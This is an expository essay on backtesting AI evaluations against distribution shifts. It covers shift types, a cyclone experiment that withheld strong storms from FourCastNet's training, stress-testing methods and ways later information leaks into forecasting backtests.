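# Backtesting AI evaluations against distribution shifts absent from training data

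## What it means to backtest an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests how a model behaves on a chosen set of tasks. People who rely on its score usually want to know how the model will behave later, on cases nobody has collected yet, so they are in effect using the score as a forecast. Backtesting checks such forecasts against the past. An evaluator picks an earlier date, makes the prediction using only the information available then, and compares it with what happened afterwards. The difficult cases are those where conditions changed in between, so that the later data differ from the data on which developers trained or tested the model, which statisticians call a distribution shift.

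Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints by topic, and in spring the model sorts 90% of them correctly. In summer the company starts selling in a new country. Its evaluator forecasts 88% accuracy, but the measured accuracy is 70%.

The model's accuracy fell by 20 points, to 70%. The forecast missed by 18 points, which is a separate fault, because an evaluator who had predicted 70% would have been exactly right even though the model did just as badly. The spring evaluation may also have overstated the model's accuracy. If many of its test cases were also in the training data, accuracy on complaints the model hadn't seen might have been nearer 75% all along, and the new country would have lowered it by only about five points. The 70% may be wrong too, since whoever marked the summer answers may have marked more strictly.

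*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Census workers had written the training samples, while the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the training source did substantially worse on the official test. The held-out error was an accurate measure of performance on the Census workers' handwriting but a poor forecast of performance on the students' handwriting.

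Measurement faults can be just as large. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date, so the score can change while the model stays the same. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, with the paper's simple scaffold (the program that supplies a model with tools and runs it step by step). With the best public scaffold, the same model reached 62.2%. New benchmark versions cause similar problems. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and found that a doubling on the old version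 corresponded to a factor of roughly 2.3 on the new one. Joining the two series would therefore show a change in progress that is partly due to the new version of the test.

### The procedure

A backtest of a forecast has five steps.

1. Choose a cutoff date, which forecasters call the forecast origin, and a horizon, the distance from that date to the outcome.
2. Fit the forecasting method on data from before the cutoff, then freeze the forecast: write down the prediction and the scoring rule before looking at the outcome.
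3. Reveal the later outcome.
4. Score the forecast against it, next to a simple baseline.
5. Move the cutoff and repeat.

Backtesting comes from finance and forecasting research. Thomas and colleagues trace the idea to financial engineering, and banks still backtest value-at-risk, their estimate of how much a portfolio may lose. The US regulator of national banks, the OCC (2026), lists outcomes analysis as part of model validation, though its guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) credit Armstrong and Grohman (1972) with the first detailed account of moving the cutoff forward.

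Step five repeats the test with a moving cutoff because a single cutoff yields only one forecast for each horizon, and its error may reflect something peculiar to that period, such as the Christmas season in a sales series. As the cutoff moves, the evaluator can keep all earlier data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest data as new data arrive (a rolling window). Either way, cases used for testing at one cutoff become fitting data at the next, and a coding mistake can let later information into an earlier forecast.

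Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models using an expanding window. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method on the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted on the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. The most accurate method predicted a summary score of general capability from release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that summary score. For the best models of each period, its root-mean-square error (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.082, compared with 0.125 for predicting the benchmark score directly from release date. For their forecasts they used the second most accurate method, with an error of 0.095, because its inputs were public for the leading models. They forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. They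 acknowledged that the backtest had few leading models in each of its three test periods. They also warned that the forecasts might be too low, because the method didn't account for the recent development of models that use much more computation while answering. An error of 0.082 on older models is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts will be after such a change.

A finer version treats each model release as its own cutoff. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a predictor that is given data only from models older than the target, plus a few of the target's own scores. For DeepSeek-R1, with 23 older models to learn from, the median error was 22.9% of the true score when the predictor had one of R1's scores and 5.1% when it had ten. The same design works for questions about the world. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks AI agents questions as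 of past dates and lets them search only material published by then.

### What can change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of model input X and correct answer Y occurs. Researchers classify these changes by what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. For example, customers in a new country might write longer complaints, but a complaint about a late parcel is still about a late parcel. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for instance, more patients have influenza, but its symptoms are the same as before. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in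 loan policy, after which the same application may carry a different risk.

Covariate shift alone can produce the entire drop in accuracy in the complaints case. Suppose the model is right on 95% of short complaints and 65% of long ones. If five in six complaints are short, overall accuracy is 90%. If the new country reverses that mix, overall accuracy falls to 70%, even though the model is as accurate on each kind as before. An evaluator who had separate scores for short and long complaints and knew the new mix could have forecast the 70% exactly. The effect of concept shift can't be forecast this way, because the accuracy on each kind changes too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers.

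Label shift falls between the two because it changes P(Y | X), but in a way that Bayes' theorem predicts from the new label frequencies. Suppose 90% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients have a particular symptom. If 10% of all patients have influenza, 50% of those with the symptom have it; if 30% of all patients do, the share rises to 79%. An analyst who knows the new frequency of influenza can correct for this change. Identifying the type of shift is harder. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), an analyst who must infer the new label frequencies from unlabelled cases cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the data alone. The type of shift is then an assumption of the forecast, and a backtest tests that assumption together with the rest of the forecast.

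Shifts also differ in pace. Drift is gradual, as when customers' vocabulary changes a little each month. A regime shift is abrupt, and may change the relationships between variables as well as their levels. Hewamalage and colleagues note that "structural break", econometricians' term for a sudden change in a series, overlaps considerably with what machine-learning researchers call sudden concept drift. (Many machine-learning researchers use "concept drift" for any change in P(Y | X), fast or slow.) Pace affects how much evidence a backtest provides. Twenty monthly cutoffs give something like twenty overlapping tests of gradual drift, but only one test of a break if the series contains just one.

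*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the world from changes in the data pipeline, the software that prepares a model's inputs. In its example, a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave sees recorded listening fall. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the step that matches users to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The second case can look like concept shift, because users with zero recorded activity now leave less often than such users did before, although the link between true listening and leaving has not changed.

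Mistaking a pipeline failure for a real change in behaviour can badly distort an evaluation. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, by reweighting old labelled cases to resemble the new inputs. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the pipeline's matching step had failed. Assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error in the second case, 0.09. Pipeline changes also affect collections of web text. Thomas and colleagues found that the sharpest yearly change in the mix of topics in three such collections came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, widened its coverage. The number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the others. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model performs as the world changes should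 not score the forecast on an outcome that a broken or enlarged pipeline produced.

### Three senses of "absent from training data"

A condition can be absent from the model's training data, from the data the evaluator used to fit the forecast, or from the evaluator's experience. People who call a condition "unseen" often don't specify which of these they mean, and a test condition may be unseen in one sense but not the others.

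Thomas and colleagues ran a test in which the shift was absent only from the data used to make the forecast. They had two of Google's Gemma 3 models judge whether image-title pairs posted on Reddit from 2012 to 2019 were true or fake. All the posts predate the models' training cutoff of August 2024, so the models may have been trained on similar material. But each forecast of a year's accuracy used only earlier years, and the older those years were, the larger the error. Conversely, a coding problem from last week is absent from the training data of a model finished last year, but an evaluator who has already watched ten other models attempt it can fit a forecast to their results.

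The evaluator's own knowledge of past events is the hardest to control. Someone who sets a cutoff in late 2019 can hide 2020 data from the model and the statistical method, but will still remember the pandemic when deciding which method to try. When Pimpale and colleagues were designing their backtest, the scores they used for it were on a public leaderboard. Their forecast for January 2026, published in February 2025, avoids this problem because nobody had seen the outcome.

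### Scoring the forecast

An evaluator can score a forecast on level (how many points it was off), direction (whether performance rose or fell as predicted), or ranking (whether it put several models in the right order). Each score needs a baseline, because a forecast that contains little information can do well on any of them. The usual baseline is persistence, the forecast that the next value will equal the last one.

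For level, the skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of persistence. A perfect forecast gets 1, persistence itself gets 0, and anything worse is negative. In the complaints case, persistence would have predicted 90% and missed by 20 points, while the evaluator missed by 18, so the skill is 1 − 18/20, or 0.1. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of score, long used in weather forecasting, to language models that predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. The best model reached 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on noisier reward curves, but forecasts of a single AI research agent's progress did not beat persistence. Failing to beat persistence need not mean that the forecaster is poor. If a series is a random walk, in which each step is pure chance, persistence is the best possible forecast, as Hewamalage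 and colleagues point out, and any method that appears to beat it has been lucky.

Forecasts of direction need a different baseline, since persistence predicts no change. The natural baseline is the direction in which scores on the task usually move, which can differ between tasks even for the same model. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent material in a citation-prediction task but better in a news-question task. A forecaster who always predicted a decline would appear skilled on the citation task but get the news task wrong.

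A forecast can rank models correctly and still be far off on their scores. In the invented example below, the mild forecast subtracts two points from every model's old score, and the steep forecast predicts a large fall.

| | Before the shift | Mild forecast | Steep forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 68 | 70 |
| Model B | 85 | 83 | 69 | 64 |
| Model C | 80 | 78 | 60 | 61 |
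| Mean error in level | 20 (as persistence) | 18 | 2.7 | |

The mild forecast ranks the models correctly, but its accuracy predictions are 18 points too high on average. Persistence also ranks them correctly, so the mild forecast's ranking is no improvement on it. The steep forecast predicts the level of accuracy far better, with a skill of 0.87, but it ranks B ahead of A, and a company that chose its model by this forecast would lose six points of accuracy. Which forecast is preferable depends on the decision. A company choosing among the three models needs the correct order. For a regulator who requires at least 80% accuracy, the level matters, and the mild forecast would have led the regulator to approve two models that fell far short of that threshold.

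Thomas and colleagues explain the divergence by splitting each error into a part that all models share and a part specific to each model. The shared part (18 points for the mild forecast) cannot change the models' order because it moves every model equally. They found the same effect in real data from monthly forecasts for 19 models. Persistence had an error about 20% lower than a plain average of all past scores, but the advantage shrank to 3.3% once they removed the shared part. Persistence also picked the best model less often than the plain average did.

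## Removing a condition from training and then testing on it

An evaluator can test a model on an unfamiliar condition by removing every case of one kind from an existing dataset, training the model on the rest and testing it on the removed cases. This allows more tests than waiting for conditions to change, when the evaluator can also rarely be sure that the training data contained nothing similar. The model cannot have learned from the removed cases because the evaluator chose its training data, although the evaluator still knows about them.

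### Ways to split the data

Suppose the company that sorts customer complaints has three years of complaints from five countries, each recording the sum of money in dispute. Most evaluators would hold out a random share, say 15%. The test complaints then come from the same countries, months and range of sums as the training complaints, so the result is an in-distribution score. This score is useful as a control, but it doesn't measure performance under a shift.

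In a leave-one-domain-out split of data from five countries, the evaluator trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each country has been the test set once. The five results are a reasonable guide to performance in a sixth country if it differs from the five about as much as they differ from one another.

A leave-one-period-out split removes a stretch of time from the training data, and the choice of stretch affects how hard the test is. If the evaluator removes the middle year, the model trains on complaints from before and after it, and under gradual drift the missing year will resemble a blend of its neighbours. Removing the last year is harder for the model and closer to real forecasting, because the model has no later data to train on.

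In a severity split, the evaluator trains the model on mild cases and tests it on severe ones, such as training on disputes under $1,000 and testing on those above. Every test case therefore lies outside the range of the training data on the chosen measure. Withholding a country does not guarantee such a difference, because that country may be much like the other four.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, write such designs as a pair of functions. A describing function c maps each case s to a description e = c(s). An assigning function f then maps each description to "seen" or "unseen", and it may look at the whole dataset to do so, for instance to find the 85th percentile. Developers train and tune the model only on the seen cases. For the complaints, the four splits look like this:

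| Split | c(s) | f marks as unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not used | a random 15% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | country | one chosen country |
| Leave-one-period-out | date | one chosen year |
| Severity | sum in dispute | the top 15% |

The choice of c determines what kind of shift the test contains, and f determines how much of it to withhold. An evaluator can change either one independently, without new data.

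Navarro and colleagues applied the recipe to about 45,000 traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, to test models that predict the paths road users will take. One version of c counted the bystanders in a scene who had no bearing on what the car should do, and f withheld the 15% of scenes with the most such bystanders. The researchers then masked the bystanders out of those scenes. Another version scored how dangerous the scene was for the car, and f again withheld the top 15%. The last version described the shape of the road network, and f withheld the clusters of road layouts that differed most from the rest.

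With a random split, the error in the predicted final position was on average less than 1% higher on unseen scenes than on seen ones. It rose by 21% for the crowded scenes, 11% for the dangerous ones and 13% for the unusual roads. The dangerous scenes had the smallest rise in position error of the three groups, but their rate of predicted collisions rose by 26%, while the rate fell for the other two.

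These percentages combine the effect of unfamiliarity with any difference in difficulty between the seen and unseen cases. The withheld road layouts were mostly long straight corridors, and a crude baseline model that used only the car's own past path had a final-position error nearly 5% lower on them than on the seen layouts. Severe cases, by contrast, tend to be harder for any model, including one trained on plenty of them.

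The paper's stability score, which compares each model with the same design trained on a random split, doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty either. Wayformer, the most accurate model, had a final-position error of 2.11 metres on seen scenes and 2.36 on unseen ones in the danger split, compared with 2.31 and 2.33 in the random split. Its stability score on the danger split was slightly above 1, which means no loss, largely because removing the dangerous scenes had made the remaining ones easier and the score averages over seen and unseen scenes. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, an evaluator has to test two models on the same severe cases, one trained with such cases and one without.

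### The cyclone experiment

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison on weather forecasts in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI weather model could learn from weaker tropical cyclones how the strongest ones behave.

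Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Repeating the step gives a forecast of several days. The model learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, and below 970 hPa to Category 5.

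They made five training sets from data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the model on each, starting from different random weights, so that the result would not depend on one lucky or unlucky run.

| Version | Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthened to about the right category, though somewhat too weak |
| Rand | A random 25%, but no strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
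| noTC | Every moment with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics (25%) | Stalled near 980 hPa, or weakened |
| noWP | Moments with such a cyclone in the Western Pacific | In that basin, strengthened; often below 970 hPa, but weaker than Full |
| noNA | Moments with such a cyclone in the North Atlantic | In that basin, strengthened; often below 970 hPa, but weaker than Full |

Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so removing the snapshots with strong cyclones also removes the ordinary weather everywhere else at those moments. A model might then do worse simply because it has a quarter less data. The Rand version controls for this because it lost just as many snapshots, spread over the seasons in the same way, but kept all the strong cyclones. Any difference between Rand and noTC therefore comes from which data are missing.

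When Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, they also removed the two snapshots before each storm reached Category 3. In the last stage of training, FourCastNet learns to predict two steps ahead, so a snapshot from twelve hours earlier would have had the strong storm as its target.

They tested the versions on the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5. For each storm, they ran every copy of the model from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version. They ran the full set twice, starting one day before each storm passed the 988 hPa threshold and then one day after.

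In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. Almost all the Full and Rand forecasts had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every noTC forecast had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone who relied on noTC would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in the forecast that anything was wrong.

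The same pattern held across all 20 storms. When noTC started from the weak phase, it followed the real storm for about a day. Then, as the pressure approached 988 hPa, the lowest tropical value in its training data, its storms almost stopped strengthening. When it started from a storm already below 988 hPa, it forecast that the storm would weaken. No noTC forecast reached the lowest pressure that ERA5 recorded. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

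The noTC version predicted the storms' tracks about as well as Full did, probably because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare. An evaluator who checked only the tracks would have missed this problem.

It would also have passed on the ordinary scores. Full, Rand and noTC had similar accuracy for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid, so if a model's error doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, the global average would rise by only about half a per cent. The score on weaker cyclones is more troubling. It covers only the relevant kind of weather, yet it was still similar for all three versions, because all of them had trained on storms of that strength.

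A physical check also failed to distinguish Full from noTC. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure gradient balances the outward forces on the air. Neither model reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, and Full came no closer than noTC, although Full's forecasts were far better. A model's physics can be wrong while its intensity forecasts are fairly good, as long as it has trained on storms of similar strength.

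#### What transferred between oceans

The two versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean each did much better than noTC on Category 5 storms in that ocean. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested, and noWP did about as well as Full on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because location is implicit in the model's inputs, so the model could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

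They suggest that noWP and noNA performed worse than Full because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. noWP lost far more of them than noNA did, since the Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the removals in noTC and the North Atlantic for about 9%. A training set with the same number of strong cyclones removed at random from all oceans would have tested this explanation, but none of the five was built that way.

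Other storms did not help at all, even though the noTC training set contained many pressures below 988 hPa from winter storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. In the tropics, winds get stronger as pressure falls, whereas outside them a very low pressure often comes with weak winds. The pressures in the test were therefore within the range of the training data, but the combinations of pressure, wind and other variables were not. An evaluator who defines severity by one variable can misjudge whether a case is new to the model.

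The experiment tested only unseen storms that were much stronger than those in training, because it withheld Categories 3 to 5 and tested on Category 5. The noTC forecasts went roughly 8 hPa past the strongest tropical storm in their training data before they stalled. A model trained on the full record might therefore be able to forecast a storm only slightly stronger than any in that record, but the experiment did not test a step that small.

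Sun and colleagues tested only one model. They expect the same weakness in others because current AI weather models learn in a similar way, but they became more cautious about this claim. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that AI weather models "will fail" on extremes with no precedent anywhere in the world. They changed this to "might fail" in the published version.

### Later evidence on unprecedented weather

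In April 2024 Dubai had about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for its region. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the event up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar events from other parts of the world in the training data, and call such transfer "translocation". The case fits the result for the two oceans, but it is weaker evidence because nobody retrained the models without those similar events to see whether the forecast would fail.

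A broader test seemed to support the pessimistic reading. Zhang and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2026, examined later weather that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017. Three AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin increased. ECMWF, the European weather centre, did better with its high-resolution forecast, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion.

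Two groups have since argued that the comparison was unfair. The three AI models each issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow will be either 36 °C or 42 °C with equal probability. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 39 °C. On days like this, the model never predicts a record and is three degrees too low whenever one is set. An evaluator who looks only at record days will conclude that the model can't handle extremes, even though no one could forecast the average better. ECMWF's high-resolution run simulates one physically possible future rather than the average, so it will sometimes predict the extreme.

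The remedy is to score probabilistic forecasts on all days, including those when no record fell. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) did this for land areas in 2022, comparing four AI systems that produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They measured how far a case lies beyond past experience by its depth, d = (x − r)/s, where x is the observed value, r the old record for that place and month, and s the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme. They then raised the depth threshold step by step. The AI systems were better on heat and cold records at almost every depth and lead time. Their advantage grew with depth for heat but shrank for wind.

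In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39–45% of the heat records in 2022, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. For Google's AI system WeatherNext 2, the share was 9–17%. But a standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, which means much of the gap came from a bias that forecasters already know how to adjust. The correction also made the ensemble predict records too often, and WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores.

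Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted deep heat records too often, while Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted records too rarely. They may disagree because they used different reconstructions of the weather as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to single-valued forecasts for 2020, changing only the reconstruction reversed the ranking of some models.

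This work weakens Zhang and colleagues' case but not the cyclone result. All five versions of FourCastNet had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms, so a tendency to predict the average cannot explain why Full reached Category 5 and noTC did not. The record-breaking heat of 2022 was also new in a different way. A temperature that sets a monthly record in one town may be ordinary in a hotter one, and the AI systems had trained on data from the whole globe. Most local records are therefore probably closer to noWP and noNA than to noTC.

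Chalumeau and colleagues tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025, and compared them with the physics-based ensemble. The AI models were clearly better at predicting where storms would go. The strongest, Google's FGN, assigned a higher probability to the true position than the ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough detected tracks to score. FGN and GenCast, another Google model, also kept a realistic link between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 in their forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

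FGN and GenCast both still forecast peak winds that were too low. The study's results with newer models also support the warning about global scores. In the 2021–2023 storms, GenCast and a successor of FourCastNet differed by about 1% in global score. Near cyclones, GenCast scored 3–5% better for most of the forecast period, but for about the first six days it underestimated peak winds by more than the FourCastNet successor did. Even a score restricted to the right region can therefore miss errors in peak wind, which matter most to people in the storm's path.

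These improvements are real, but they don't answer Sun and colleagues' question, because the models in the 178-storm study, like Full, were trained on past years that included strong cyclones. It is still unknown whether a probabilistic model trained without Category 3–5 cyclones would also stall.

The closest thing to an answer comes from a rainfall study, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which describes StormGen, a model that generates the course of a rainstorm. Its developers drew a boundary separating the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the rest, and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 versions of what followed. Many of the generated storms fell beyond the boundary,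 some close to the longest and most intense withheld storms.

So a learned model can go beyond its training data in at least one severity split. But StormGen's task was easier than forecasting in one respect, because the developers told it to produce a storm of the extreme type, as they had defined it from the training data. FourCastNet had to infer from the state of the atmosphere that an extreme storm was coming, and noTC failed to do this. A model that can produce extremes on request may still fail to predict them at the right time.

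### Constructing the stress at test time

Withholding works only for conditions that have already occurred often enough to fill a test set. For rarer or unprecedented conditions, an evaluator can leave the trained model unchanged and alter its inputs. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) do this for hurricanes, using an optimisation method to search for small changes to the recorded weather that lead a weather model to a chosen outcome. Hurricane Fiona moved northward over the Atlantic in 2022. With slight changes to its starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal obtained similar results for four other hurricanes.

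*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) proposes a general form of the method for time series forecasts, such as those of electricity demand, patients' vital signs and prices. Most robustness tests of these forecasts add random noise to the inputs or delete values at random, but real failures have more structure. In February 2021, for example, Winter Storm Uri brought Texas record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages, one leading to another, and the blackout lasted for days.

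An evaluator would build each test case with a failure operator φ, a rule that turns an ordinary input X into a stressed one, φ(X; Θ). The parameters Θ describe the event in terms an expert in the field would recognise. For a power grid, the evaluator might take a normal week in January, raise demand by 30% over one day, hold it there for three days, and switch off a fifth of the temperature sensors a few hours after the peak. Running the same event with demand increases of 10%, 20% and 30% shows how large the increase must be before the forecasts fail. Repeating the test with all the sensors on shows how much of the error the missing readings caused.

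Zhao, Xu and Xue want every benchmark to cover four kinds of failure: a short disturbance in one series, a short breakdown in the relationship between several, a lasting change in one series, and a lasting change that spreads from one series to others. The method needs no retraining, so an evaluator can use it on a model whose training data are secret. It also partly protects against memorised test data, since a model that has memorised the original week was not trained on the altered one.

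The weakness of synthetic scenarios is that somebody has to imagine the stress. Zhao, Xu and Xue consider the objection that a synthetic disaster is only a "researcher's caricature" of a real one. They reply that a scenario is valid if it has the right structure, wherever it came from, and that historical disasters are too few to test on alone. They are right about the scarcity, but a designer must know the right structure before building it, and usually learns it from a disaster that has happened. An evaluator in 2019 could have combined a surge in demand with a loss of sensors, because both were familiar, but no combination of familiar conditions would have included one that nobody had listed.

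The evaluator may also have to invent the correct answer. If the stress only corrupts the inputs, as when a sensor fails, true demand is unchanged and the evaluator knows what the model should have predicted. If the stress changes people's behaviour, as the lockdowns of 2020 did, the evaluator must also invent the demand that would have followed. A model could then lose points for disagreeing with that invented demand even when it is wrong. Hakim and Agrawal face the same difficulty, since no observations exist of a Fiona that turned west. In the cyclone experiment, by contrast, all 20 test storms were real. Zhao, Xu and Xue argue for a method but report no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence yet on whether scores under constructed stress predict performance in real crises.

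### The cost of retraining

Withholding a condition takes a lot of compute because the model must be trained from scratch. A trained copy of FourCastNet has already learned from the strong cyclones, and further training on milder weather would not undo that. Each of the 25 copies took about seven days to train on four A100 chips, or 700 chip-days in all. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes much less compute to train than newer weather models, and they said they tested only one model and one type of extreme because of the compute required.

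Applying the same design to a frontier language model would require repeating all of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text. It would take at least one run with the condition withheld and another for the random-removal control, not counting repeat runs. A developer has little commercial reason to pay for a deliberately incomplete model, and outside evaluators generally have neither the computing power nor the training data.

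More money would not fully solve the problem of removing a condition from text. A line of code can find every snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, but no such rule finds every document that bears on a subject like bank runs, which turns up in novels, lecture notes, forum jokes and translations, often without the term itself. In the terms of ControlledShifts, the describing function c is hard to write for text, and every document it misses weakens the claim that the condition was absent from training.

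When the full design takes too much compute, evaluators have three alternatives. They can withhold a condition only from fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, but the model may already know the condition from its pretraining text. They can run the full design on a small model, but must then assume that a large one would respond to the gap in the same way. Or they can test on the period after the training data's cutoff date, which is already withheld, provided that no later information has reached the model by another route.

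## Keeping later information out of a backtest

Forecasters call it leakage when information from after the forecast date gets into a backtest. The backtest then partly measures how well the system recalls or looks up the answer. The score is usually too good, because a live forecast can't use later information.

Later information can enter a backtest in five main ways. The model may have read about the outcome in pretraining, a search may return pages written later, someone may have later revised the data, the training and test periods may overlap, and the designer may have chosen the test knowing what happened.

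### How later information gets in

Many forecasting systems let a language model search the web before it answers. Evaluators who backtest them usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on 393 past questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Google searches with the date filter on yielded about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

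One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search results included a missile database first published in 2017, whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a December 2023 launch. Pages can also reveal an answer by what they leave out. A CNN timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which settles a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

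El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer, an open model from OpenAI scored 0.24 with no pages, 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with pages that strongly leaked the answer, so all the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from leaks. The average effect across a benchmark would be smaller, because the researchers picked questions whose answers had leaked.

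Today's search engines rank old pages by today's associations, so a search can leak later information even when it returns only pages from before the cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A plain keyword search would avoid this problem, though it would also find less.

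*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) added a second filter, a model that checks each search result for later content before the forecaster reads it. The paper's audit found 1.37% leakage in what got through. That is a large improvement, but the forecasters could read up to 20 results per question. If 1.37% of results leak, independently of one another, a forecaster that reads all 20 will see at least one leak on about 24% of questions, though not necessarily one that reveals the answer.

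Revised data are harder to notice because they carry the right dates. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001, and Paleka and colleagues point out that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest set in 2000 that relied on such a database would use profits that no investor saw that year. Economists avoid this with data vintages, copies of a series as it stood on a given date, but this works only where someone saved them. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) backtested forecasts of US growth and inflation from 150 monthly starting points, each time using only the figures published by that month. They also scored the forecasts against the first published estimate, because later revisions contain information that nobody had at the time.

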